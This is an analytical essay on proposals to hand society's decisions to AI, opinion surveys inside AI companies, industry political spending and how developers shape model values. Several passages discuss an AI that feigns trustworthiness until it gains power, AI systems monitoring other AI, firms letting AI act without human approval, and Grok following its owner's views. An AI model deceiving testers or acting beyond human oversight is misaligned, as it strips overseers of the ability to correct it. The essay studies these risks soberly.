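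Teslo calls this the most concrete account of a handover available. It is much more cautious than asking a godlike AI to do as it likes, because it leaves many rivals able to resist a bad system and gives researchers years to look for faults. It would still be a drastic change. According to the podcast summary, only 8 per cent of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. Strikes would then threaten employers much less than they did in the nineteenth century. People would have to keep political power for years after losing most of their economic power.

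The proposal resembles Technocracy's promise of abundance with little work. But the Technocrats planned no way for citizens to refuse or reverse the scheme, while Kokotajlo and his co-authors try to preserve that ability until the AI can be trusted. This kind of handover doesn't accept human losses for the sake of progress, so it avoids the third part of the test. Whether people have a veto depends on how long the process stays reversible.

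### Consent and verification

Teslo mainly objects that supporters of a handover rarely explain when humanity would agree to it. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean afterwards, or what part most people's consent would play. Alexander writes that "we" might determine an AI to be aligned, but "we" could mean a company's staff, a government or everyone. Companies or governments could hold a vote, but the result would bind people who voted no, and probably also people not yet born. Ordinary elections bind the losers too, but only until the next election.

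She also doubts that anyone could verify an AI's benevolence. An AI that wanted power for its own ends would have every reason to behave well until it had that power, so good behaviour beforehand is weaker evidence than observers might hope. To take invented numbers, suppose people are 90 per cent sure an AI is trustworthy before they test it. A trustworthy AI passes the test 99 per cent of the time, and a deceptive one passes 95 per cent of the time because it can guess what the testers want. If the AI passes, people should be only 90.4 per cent sure it is trustworthy. If a deceptive AI passed just 5 per cent of the time, they should be 99.4 per cent sure.

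A test is useful if deceptive systems fail it, and running many tests that they can pass adds very little. Researchers might do better by studying an AI's internal workings, or by giving it a little power at a time and watching what it does. This gradual approach helps with mistakes and bad habits, but it works less well against a deceptive AI that waits until nobody can take the power back.

Alexander can reply that he asks for a handover only once people are satisfied, so an AI that nobody can verify should never get control. That answers Teslo in principle, but a government that feared losing to a rival might be satisfied rather easily, as when the Atomic Energy Commission approved a reactor near Detroit before the safety questions were settled.

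### The lack of a stable alternative

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, accepts that a handover is deeply unwanted but asks what its critics would do instead. He argues that every alternative he knows of, except not building superintelligence at all, is either worse or too unstable to last. He says AI companies mostly know that people don't want a handover and have no better solution, so they talk about doing something democratic and hope to work it out later.

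He discusses a proposal by Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI and wants humans to stay in control. Barak would use AI to monitor other AI and would keep aligned systems far enough ahead of misaligned ones to contain them. But this requires a limit on how fast AI improves, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. Parekh prefers a future in which billions of AI systems work for eight billion people. That would avoid a single ruler, but it might not last, because a firm or an army that let its AI act without waiting for human approval could outpace rivals that didn't, and they would have to copy it.

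An OpenAI employee who posts as roon makes a similar point in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. Organisations that have bet on AI have done so well, he says, that they end up speeding up its arrival and "giving more of oneself to it", whatever their original goals. On this view a handover needs no decision, because people would hand over one task after another, each time for a good reason, until few were left.

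Mowshowitz makes a good case that keeping control of superintelligence would be hard. He doesn't show that a handover would be any more stable than human control, since an AI ruler would also have to deal with rival AI systems and with people who never accepted it. His argument also rests on the plans people have thought of so far, and they haven't been trying for long. But critics of a handover who want superintelligence soon still need to explain how people would keep control of it. Critics who would rather not build it avoid that problem, but they need a treaty that lasts, and the *AI 2040* delay would test whether rivals could keep one.

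### The charge of descent from eugenics

Gebru and Torres argued in 2024 that a family of ideas behind advanced AI descends from eugenics. They call it TESCREAL, after transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These movements share members and ideas. They range from groups that hoped to defeat death with machines to philosophers who prioritize people in the distant future. In Gebru and Torres's account, the eugenicists' wish to perfect humanity survived in transhumanism, and then in the hope that superintelligence would create a race of superior beings.

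The biologist Julian Huxley is the best link between transhumanism and eugenics. He popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay and was president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. But he defined transhumanism as "man remaining man, but transcending himself", which does not describe a world where machines have replaced people. Bernal's book, published nearly thirty years before Huxley's essay, comes much closer to describing one.

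An idea can descend from eugenics without containing eugenic doctrine. The eugenicist Ronald Fisher developed many of the methods of modern statistics, and nobody thinks a drug trial is eugenic because it uses them. To show that an idea is eugenic, a critic has to find that doctrine in the idea itself. This isn't difficult with AI succession. The eugenicists ranked people by mental ability and thought the lower ranks should have no descendants, and some successionists rank humans below AI and draw a similar conclusion. That resemblance would be just as troubling without the historical link through Huxley.

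The label is a poor fit for many of the other people it covers. According to Parekh, Alexander says that almost everyone in AI safety opposes succession. Effective altruists and rationalists raised much of the early alarm about AI killing everyone, and a critic who groups them with Davis has to explain why they work so hard to prevent what Davis welcomes. Transhumanists also generally want people to choose their own enhancements, whereas a superintendent in Virginia chose sterilization for Carrie Buck. The choice may be less free if everyone else has enhanced themselves, but this is a different problem from compulsion.

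Torres argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that most people in these movements want a superior species to take over and disagree only about where it should come from. Successionists would let AI replace humans outright. The others want to become the new species themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. Torres distinguishes a coexistence view, in which ordinary humans live alongside these transformed people, from a replacement view, in which the transformed people replace them.

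This is a useful correction, because someone can oppose AI succession without wanting biological humans to last. Bernal's future had no AI, yet ordinary people still ended up in a zoo. Torres's examples are weaker than the distinction. Torres notes that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, thinks people must merge with machines to survive, and that Amodei has written about digital minds helping humanity to "transcend its physical limitations". Yet Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say that the species should die out. Torres infers extinction from a forecast that transformed people wouldn't keep the rest around, and a person who wants coexistence may disagree with that forecast.

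*Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) opens with a New York Times columnist asking the investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated and said "I don't know". When pressed, he said yes, but added that he wanted people to transform themselves radically. His hesitation is odd and perhaps revealing, but his answer is closer to Bernal's position than to Davis's.

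### Why the idea appeals to people who build AI

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, has tried to explain why ideas like Davis's spread among AI builders. Many builders believe that AI might kill everyone, that they are helping to create it, and that they are good people. Kulveit argues that because holding all three beliefs is uncomfortable, any story that relieves the discomfort will tend to spread, whether or not it is true. In the successionist story, the builders are heroes on the right side of history, and the future is good even if it has no humans in it. He adds that chatbots may spread gentler versions of this story, because people can come to sympathize with a chatbot that talks about being conscious or about a partnership between humans and AI.

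Kulveit's account resembles Acemoglu and Johnson's view of how elites excuse the suffering they cause, as Lesseps did at Suez. Its weakness is that a similar story could explain almost any belief. For example, fear of AI might spread because people enjoy feeling that they know a terrible secret. A motive for believing something doesn't make it false, so the arguments for succession still need answering one by one. Kulveit replies that hardly any philosophers accept these arguments, so their quality can't explain their appeal. His explanation would be easier to trust if someone showed that belief in succession rises when people join AI companies and falls when they leave.

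Resignation can relieve the same discomfort, because people who believe nobody can stop superintelligence needn't blame themselves for building it. Teslo describes an employee of a large AI company who said that permanent disempowerment under a benevolent AI wasn't his preferred outcome, but that nobody could stop superintelligence "at this point". But in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Teslo also said that some people in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own. That wish suggests they haven't fully talked themselves into the outcome. If there are many of them, an outside check on AI companies would have support from people inside those companies.

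## How common these views are: surveys and reports from inside AI companies

Nobody has counted how many people at AI companies want an outside force to stop them, or how many support succession or a handover. Pollsters have asked the American public about something close to a handover, and researchers and technology entrepreneurs have answered questions about related subjects. The rest of the evidence comes from people's guesses about what those around them think.

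### The American public

Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports a poll by Blue Rose Research, a firm that works mainly for Democrats. It asked slightly more than 2,000 people, chosen to represent American adults, about the futures that AI companies describe as success. In her summary, the results were:

| Opinion | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
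| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

In a random sample of this size, chance would rarely move a result by more than about two percentage points, so most of these majorities are unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the people outside the majorities were undecided. On the question about work, 20 per cent welcomed a life without it and 15 per cent were unsure. The 68 per cent may understate opposition to handing control to AI, because someone who would let AI make one major decision, such as a medical diagnosis, could disagree with the statement and still want humans in charge.

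Teslo calls the poll a rejection of "AI gone right", but that is true only if respondents accepted that it would go right. Some may have said no because they don't believe a superintelligence would be kind, and they might accept Alexander's version, in which people first become convinced that it is. The button question is also easy to answer, because pressing an imaginary button has no consequences, while a real halt would need a treaty and somebody to enforce it.

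People also oppose AI for more ordinary reasons. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57 per cent of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community and 77 per cent worried that data centres would raise electricity costs. People with these concerns may well press the button too.

### AI researchers

The largest of the researcher surveys comes from University College London. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. Their reported response rate of 7.6 per cent counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the responses they analysed came from about 4.3 per cent of those invited. Some 77 per cent of respondents worked at universities or research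 organisations, which leaves roughly 980 in companies or government. The paper doesn't separate out those at the leading AI developers.

None of the reported questions concerned succession or a handover. The closest to accelerationism was whether "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*, 29 per cent agreed and about 40 per cent disagreed. Andreessen would probably not see many of the 29 per cent as allies, because a researcher can want both rapid progress and strict safety laws. Two thirds of the sample thought that the creators of AI systems should be held responsible for what those systems do.

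O'Donovan and colleagues also asked what one thing most worried respondents about AI. About 3 per cent named existential risk and 1 per cent the disempowerment of humans. O'Donovan and colleagues take the first figure as evidence that extinction gets too much attention in public debate. But only 10.6 per cent named even the most common worry, malicious use, and the 3 per cent would not include a researcher who feared extinction slightly less than fraud. Respondents who didn't name disempowerment may have thought it unlikely, or may not have minded it.

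The same paper summarises a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. Given a choice of priorities, 77 per cent preferred designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23 per cent preferred directly pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people. Preferring to pursue AGI is also only a nearby belief, because a scientist can do so and intend AGI to stay under human control. In addition, 76 per cent of respondents thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, so it probably seemed remote to many of them when they chose.

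Opinions may have changed a lot since the London researchers did their survey. They finished it before companies released reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Researchers who now expect superintelligence within a few years have more reason to think about who should control it than they did in 2024.

### Technology entrepreneurs

Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra surveyed more than 600 founders and chief executives of technology companies for *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2019). These entrepreneurs were liberal on redistribution, social questions and trade but conservative on regulation, a combination rare among other rich Americans. Their dislike of regulation resembles Andreessen's, but their support for redistribution is evidence against the idea that technology elites in general are indifferent to everyone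 else's welfare. The survey took place years before ChatGPT and did not cover whether AI should rule or replace people.

### Estimates from people who know the community

Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports a handover, and that support is even higher inside AI companies. This community is a loose network of people who try to prevent advanced AI from causing disaster. Teslo based her estimate on conversations, and she had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before she published her essay.

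Teslo could be right, but people who enjoy discussing a subject are more likely to join conversations about it. If 20 per cent of the community supported a handover and supporters were twice as likely as everyone else to bring it up, a third of the people who raised the subject would be in favour, which is within her range. Supporters might instead keep quiet because the view is unpopular, which would make her figure too low.

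Williams also says that support for a handover is mainstream among effective altruists, who are influential in AI safety and especially at Anthropic. "Mainstream" could mean a fifth of them or two thirds. Williams is a campaigner as well as a witness, and argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026) that humanists should take over the lead from the movement. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) complains that outsiders judge effective altruism by its loudest minority. She points out that its members pay for mosquito nets and childhood vaccinations, and that many of them, even in AI safety, don't believe that AI will kill everyone. Her defence concerns their reputation for predicting doom, but a loud minority would also distort an estimate of how many want a handover.

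Support for succession seems to be much rarer. Teslo doubts that it is common, although she has overheard people say it would be acceptable for humanity to disappear if something better replaced it. Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer who often criticises Silicon Valley, told The Wall Street Journal that few people hold such beliefs but that they occupy "stations of great influence". Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* repeats the remark, but its main example is Sutton, who, as Landymore admits, doesn't run a large company or design its models. Alexander, who is far friendlier to a handover than Teslo or Lanier, also thinks that almost everyone in AI safety opposes succession. The three have such different sympathies that they are unlikely to share the same bias, so "few" is probably correct. None of them gives a number, and the influence Lanier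 describes would matter more than the number.

### The dispute of November 2026

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser on AI policy, gave the argument its best-known phrase. In an October lecture at Harvard, he argued against what he called the AI industry's "silent consensus", the assumption that AI is bound to take over from people in directing society, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). OpenAI published the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), on November 18. Ball says in a note at the top that the views are his own and not necessarily the company's.

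Mills reported for Axios in *Scoop* (2026) on November 25 that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. "Some employees" could mean a dozen colleagues or half the company, and the reported consensus combines a forecast ("will") with a recommendation ("should").

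Elsewhere Mills describes the common view at Anthropic as a belief that humanity should surrender "some decision-making power". Mowshowitz thinks this framing is uncharitable, since anyone who lets an AI write software has already given it some of that power. Mills also cites an old company slide, revealed in litigation, describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz traces it to a 2023 presentation and doubts that it received full corporate approval. The slide is decent evidence that someone at Anthropic found the idea either attractive or funny at the time.

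Dario Amodei answered the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that society should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security, as Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. He distinguished letting AI govern from letting it do a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also said that developers may need to limit how independently AI builds the next generation of AI.

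The distinction applies to most of the earlier remarks that Mills had collected. In February Amodei told The New York Times that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI, and he has imagined AI systems leading research groups and giving orders to the humans in them. These are large delegations, but a hospital or laboratory can usually reverse them. A passage in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* comes closer to government, describing a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think worth rewarding in humans, perhaps on principles derived from human values. The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) that his reply did not address his previous remarks.

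Williams doesn't believe the denial, citing Amodei's writing and what Williams considers much more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. Mowshowitz, who has followed Amodei's public statements closely, finds the denial consistent with them. The 2024 passage is weak support for Williams's view, because Amodei offered it as one possibility among others and has also said that humans should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. The denial is some evidence of Amodei's own views, but much weaker evidence of the views of his employees, who may disagree with him.

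Jan Leike, a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic, has also disavowed the consensus that Ball described, according to Mowshowitz. Critics accuse Anthropic of this consensus more often than any other company, but if Leike and Amodei are sincere, two of the most important people there do not share it.

Their rivals' stated position is hard to tell apart from theirs. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay" with handing society over to AI. Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* that Amodei used the same words about letting AI govern. Amodei accused unnamed chief executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" for repeating slogans about human control while building the same kind of products as everyone else. Mustafa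 Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, a rival to all of their companies, agreed with Amodei's criticism of the slogans.

The accusation is plausible. OpenAI and Meta compete with Anthropic for customers, staff and investors, and Anthropic's shares fell below their listing-day price on the day of the Axios story. Mowshowitz says that Mills's phrase for the critics, "top AI executives", is largely code for a line that often comes from OpenAI. Mills reports that some AI leaders are privately frustrated by talk of turning over decisions because it feeds a public backlash, which gives them a reason to disown the idea whether or not they agree with it. But Ball gave his lecture four weeks before the listing, so the essay's date is poor evidence of a plan to damage the listing.

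Amodei, like his rivals, has an incentive to speak against putting AI in charge. Most Americans dislike the idea, and a newly listed company gains nothing by defending it. An executive who secretly favoured a handover would have said much the same in November as one who opposed it.

### Expecting a handover and wanting one

Statements that embarrass the speaker are more informative. Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, told an interviewer that AI will leave nearly everyone permanently unemployable and dependent on government welfare. "People should be angry at me and everyone else developing AI," he said, according to Teslo. He added that he lives in a bubble and won't meet those people. This is good evidence that he expects the outcome, but much weaker evidence that he wants it, since people rarely say that anger at a plan they favour is justified.

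Ball makes the same distinction about his silent consensus. He told the Harvard audience that it exists because people in the industry "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree that it is good. He told Axios that the view is extraordinarily common in AI safety circles, and that some people who hold it think the outcome is good but others don't. His account is therefore evidence that many people are resigned to a handover, but it doesn't establish how many welcome one. Reports that such views are "common" at AI companies often merge the two groups. Musk's prediction that humans will become like pet Labradors is also easy to mistake for a wish.

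In the London survey, many people who thought AGI was inevitable did not endorse rushing towards it. Of all respondents, 51 per cent thought AGI was inevitable and 29 per cent wanted AI developed as quickly as possible. Even if everyone who wanted speed also thought AGI was inevitable, at least 22 per cent of the sample thought it was inevitable but did not endorse speed, which is more than two fifths of those who thought it inevitable.

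Still, researchers who thought AGI inevitable were much more likely than the others to favour the fastest development. Perhaps caution looks pointless to people who think the result is settled. Or perhaps people who already want AGI find it comfortable to believe that nobody can stop it, as Kulveit's account of successionism would suggest. A survey taken at one point in time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

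For governance, it matters a great deal whether an engineer is resigned to a handover or wants one. An engineer who expects it and dreads it might welcome a treaty or report a dangerous plan, while one who wants it has a reason to evade the treaty and keep the plan from being reported. If nothing interrupts them, though, both will do the same work.

### A survey that would settle the matter

A better survey would draw a random sample from everyone at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI who trains the most capable models or decides what to do with them. An outside body would have to run it, guarantee anonymity and keep contacting the people sampled until most had answered, because a self-selected 4 per cent could have unusual opinions. The survey should report senior staff's answers separately, since Lanier's claim is about a few people in powerful positions.

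The questions should keep apart what the reports from November run together. For a handover, they might be:

1. How likely is it that AI will control most of society's major decisions by 2050, with humans alive and well?
2. If people could prevent this at little cost, would you want them to?
3. Suppose you thought it would turn out well, but most people in your country voted against it. Should developers go ahead?

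The first question measures what respondents expect, and the second measures what they want. The third is whether the people affected should have a veto, a question missing from the surveys of researchers and entrepreneurs. Interviewers should ask each question twice, once about a handover that people could cancel and once about one they could not, then repeat the set for succession. They should use the same wording with the public, to avoid comparing a poll about superintelligent rulers with a survey about how fast AI should develop.

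Employees might still hide an opinion that could embarrass them or their company. Pollsters address this with a list experiment, in which they divide respondents at random into two groups. They show the first group four harmless statements and ask only how many each person agrees with. The second group sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "It would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity." If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.3, about 20 per cent accept the sensitive one, and nobody has revealed their own answer. But with 1,000 people in each group and a typical spread of answers, the estimate could easily be off by nine points either way, compared with about two for a direct question to all 2,000. The method could detect Teslo's 30 to 40 per cent, but it could not reliably tell a successionist minority of 3 per cent from none.

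Repeating the survey each year with the same people, including those who leave, would also test Kulveit's explanation of successionism. The companies would have to give the surveyors access to their staff.

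## How these values reach decisions: money, public office and model training

Emails, campaign filings and the instructions that developers write for their models are better evidence than surveys of whether AI company leaders' beliefs change what the companies do. People produced these documents while making decisions, whereas even a perfect survey would not show whether the beliefs had any effect.

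### The founding of OpenAI

In April 2026 Musk told a federal jury in Oakland, California, that OpenAI exists because Larry Page called him a speciesist. Musk had helped found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015. He was suing it, along with Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, claiming that they had betrayed its non-profit mission by adding a commercial arm. According to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had answered that this "would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives".

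If Musk's account is accurate, Page's successionism affected the industry mainly by provoking Musk to help start a competitor. But the account is his memory of a private conversation more than ten years ago, and appearing as humanity's defender helped his case.

The fear of Google is well documented, but its link to Page's philosophy is not. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes evidence that the two men agreed to build AI more safely than the profit-driven companies that Page, Sergey Brin and Mark Zuckerberg controlled. But Altman's email doesn't mention Page's philosophy, and someone who thought Page entirely benevolent could have written the same thing out of concern about a monopoly.

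The documents also complicate Musk's claim that he acted only for humanity. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he testified that nobody who hoped to profit from AI should control it, or it might end up "killing us all", then acknowledged that his own company, xAI, is for-profit. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's lawyer cross-examined him about emails in which he had backed a for-profit structure and a takeover by Tesla. In 2017, Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that they wanted to prevent an AI dictatorship, and that the terms he wanted could make him the dictator. In his diary that year, which the court unsealed before the trial, Brockman asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

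These papers record what the founders told one another and, in Brockman's case, what he told himself. They show that the founders worried about who would control AI and also wanted control or money themselves. Musk gave about $38 million and received no shares for it, which is hard to explain by a desire for profit. But when computing became expensive, he and his co-founders looked for a commercial structure. The verdict doesn't settle anyone's motives. In May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, which ended the case before jurors could weigh its merits, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*.

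### Election money

A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

Of the two main networks, Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Andreessen and Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, and Brockman and his wife together gave another $25 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to a non-profit tied to Public First, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), and Dario Amodei gave $1 million himself. Sledge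 (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, says that Anthropic barred its gifts from being spent on elections. But a gift that covers a group's other costs leaves it more of its own money for campaigns.

By June, groups that favour regulation had spent nearly $28 million and their opponents $22 million, according to Fortune (2026). Most of the pro-regulation money went on one primary in New York, where Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the accelerationists' money helped to remove an opponent but did not gain them an ally.

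Neither network did well in November's contested races. The figures below come from Sataua, except those for Colorado, which come from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

| Race | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham, by Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data-centre group | Graham lost |
| Montana, 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint, by Leading the Future | Flint conceded |
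| Florida, 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz, by Leading the Future; $857,000 for Scott Singer, by Public First | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans, by Public First | Evans lost |

White puts the South Carolina figure at nearly $4.1 million. By either figure, the AI industry spent more there than on any other competitive general election race. Graham's opponent turned the support against her by calling her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future has a much better record in primaries, where 25 of its first 28 candidates won, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. But super PACs often back candidates who would have won anyway, so that record is less impressive than it sounds. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. In October Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not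 working.

Money can influence legislators without winning seats, though, because a politician who saw what happened to Bores may decide not to regulate AI. By late October, pro-AI groups had spent $18.5 million supporting Republicans and $11 million supporting Democrats, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). That looks more like buying access than trying to change which party governs. A good deal of money remains unspent. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, their executives and investors to affiliated groups. An unsigned tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, lists two still-dormant Meta committees with another $65 million.

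The filings prove that the man who wrote the best-known accelerationist manifesto paid for a campaign with accelerationist aims, but not that he did so because of the manifesto. An investor in AI companies who had never read Hayek or Land might well give to the same campaign.

### Investors in the White House

The Campaign Legal Center, which opposes corporate money in politics, says the industry's gifts to Trump after his election in 2024 clearly won it favorable policies. Appointments are firmer evidence than the gifts. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen Horowitz to advise the White House on AI, and Scott Kupor, a managing partner at the same firm, took over the federal personnel office. Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, had worked for Peter Thiel and the AI data company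 Scale AI. Others moved from government to industry, including Dean Ball, who helped write the administration's July 2025 AI plan before he joined OpenAI.

We can trace the investors' influence from the appointments to an official text. In an executive order of December 11, 2025, Trump told Sacks and Kratsios to prepare a law overriding state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that he also told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and barred states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House published a framework calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Leading the Future has the same aim, and technology investors held the offices that drafted the framework.

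It is much harder to show that accelerationist doctrine moved them. Metcalf (2025), in *Trump 2.0 Runs on Tech Accelerationism*, argues that a shared strategy of acceleration binds the technology investors to the American far right. He says the best explanation for cuts to federal biomedical research is a belief that AI could replace most scientists. But he cites no memo or official giving that reason, and an administration that distrusted universities and wanted to shrink the government had other motives for cutting. His evidence for accelerationist influence consists mostly of quotations from Andreessen, Thiel and Verdon, none of whom wrote the budget. Sacks could have wanted a single national rule because he believes in acceleration, or because companies prefer one set of rules to fifty.

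### Attempts to override state laws

American federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, a principle called preemption. Only Congress or an agency it has authorised can make such law. Alan Butler, director of the privacy group EPIC, therefore argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws by order.

Congress has been much less accommodating than the White House. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A second attempt that year also failed, and NOTUS attributes both defeats to bipartisan opposition.

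The administration then tried to override parts of state AI laws without a new statute. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override parts of laws like Colorado's AI Act. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, had already signed a weaker replacement for that act in May, after xAI and the Justice Department had sued but before any court had ruled. The timing suggests that the lawsuits helped bring about the change. But Polis had voiced doubts about the original law when he signed it in 2024, and the legislature had already postponed it, so Colorado might have weakened it anyway.

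The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Their June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill they introduced would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, after the Democrats won the House, Trahan published a summary that called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep stricter rules. Suppose federal law gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident. Under a floor, a state could require a report within 3 days but could not allow 30. The kind of preemption that Leading the Future wants would override both state rules.

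Each version that had to attract votes has been milder than the one before it. The investors and their allies got most of what they wanted when a president's signature was enough, but much less when they needed a majority.

### How developers put values into models

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of writing that contains many sorts of opinion. Its developer then trains it to prefer some answers to others. *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, describes one way to do this. The developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution. The model drafts an answer, criticises it against one of the principles and rewrites it. The developer then trains the model on the rewritten answers.

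Next, the model produces answers in pairs, and an AI judge picks the one that fits the principles better. The developer uses these choices to train a scoring model. If two answers receive scores *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that the judge prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)), which is about 73 per cent for a one-point lead and 95 per cent for a three-point lead. Finally, the developer adjusts the original model until it tends to produce high-scoring answers. One sentence in the constitution can therefore affect millions of conversations that nobody at the company will read.

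Anthropic published a much longer constitution in January 2026. In it, the company tells Claude not to undermine human oversight of AI during the current period, and not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Training its model this way is some evidence against critics who think the company wants to hand control to AI. But Anthropic also says it aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust grows, which would be consistent with wanting a gradual handover. OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec, and trains some of its models to reason about the text before they answer.

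### Whose opinions the models express

Buyl and colleagues compared models with their developers' outlook in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2024). They asked models from several countries to describe about 4,000 political figures, then had each model rate how favourable its own descriptions were. Models from different regions rated the figures differently, and so did the same model in different languages. Among American models, Google's Gemini was especially favourable to people associated with progressive values.

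The title claims somewhat more than the method can show. A Chinese model is trained on different texts from an American one, and its developer must obey different censorship laws, so the gap between the two models may reveal little about what the engineers think. Differences among American models are more informative, because the language and law are the same.

Other studies suggest that the later stage of training strongly affects the political views models express. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers to opinion polls with those of 60 groups of Americans. Models that had learned from human ratings moved towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), David Rozado gave 24 chatbots political tests and found nearly all of them left of centre. Models without the later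 training scored near the centre, but their answers were often incoherent. He also moved a model left or right with a modest amount of extra training on partisan text.

These results don't fit the theory that models inherit their investors' politics, since Andreessen and Musk are not left of centre. The models' opinions probably come more from the training texts and from the raters and staff who decide what a good answer looks like, so an owner who wants different opinions has to intervene.

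Musk intervened repeatedly with xAI's chatbot Grok. In February 2025, users found that its standing instructions were to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the line. In July, after Musk had complained that Grok was too left-wing, xAI instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI apologised.

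Grok 4 came out the same week. When the programmer Simon Willison asked it which side it supported in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, it searched for Musk's posts before answering. Willison found no instruction to do this. xAI later explained that the model, when asked for its opinion, reasoned that it was xAI's product and looked up what the company or Musk had said. A model can therefore follow its owner's opinions without being instructed to.

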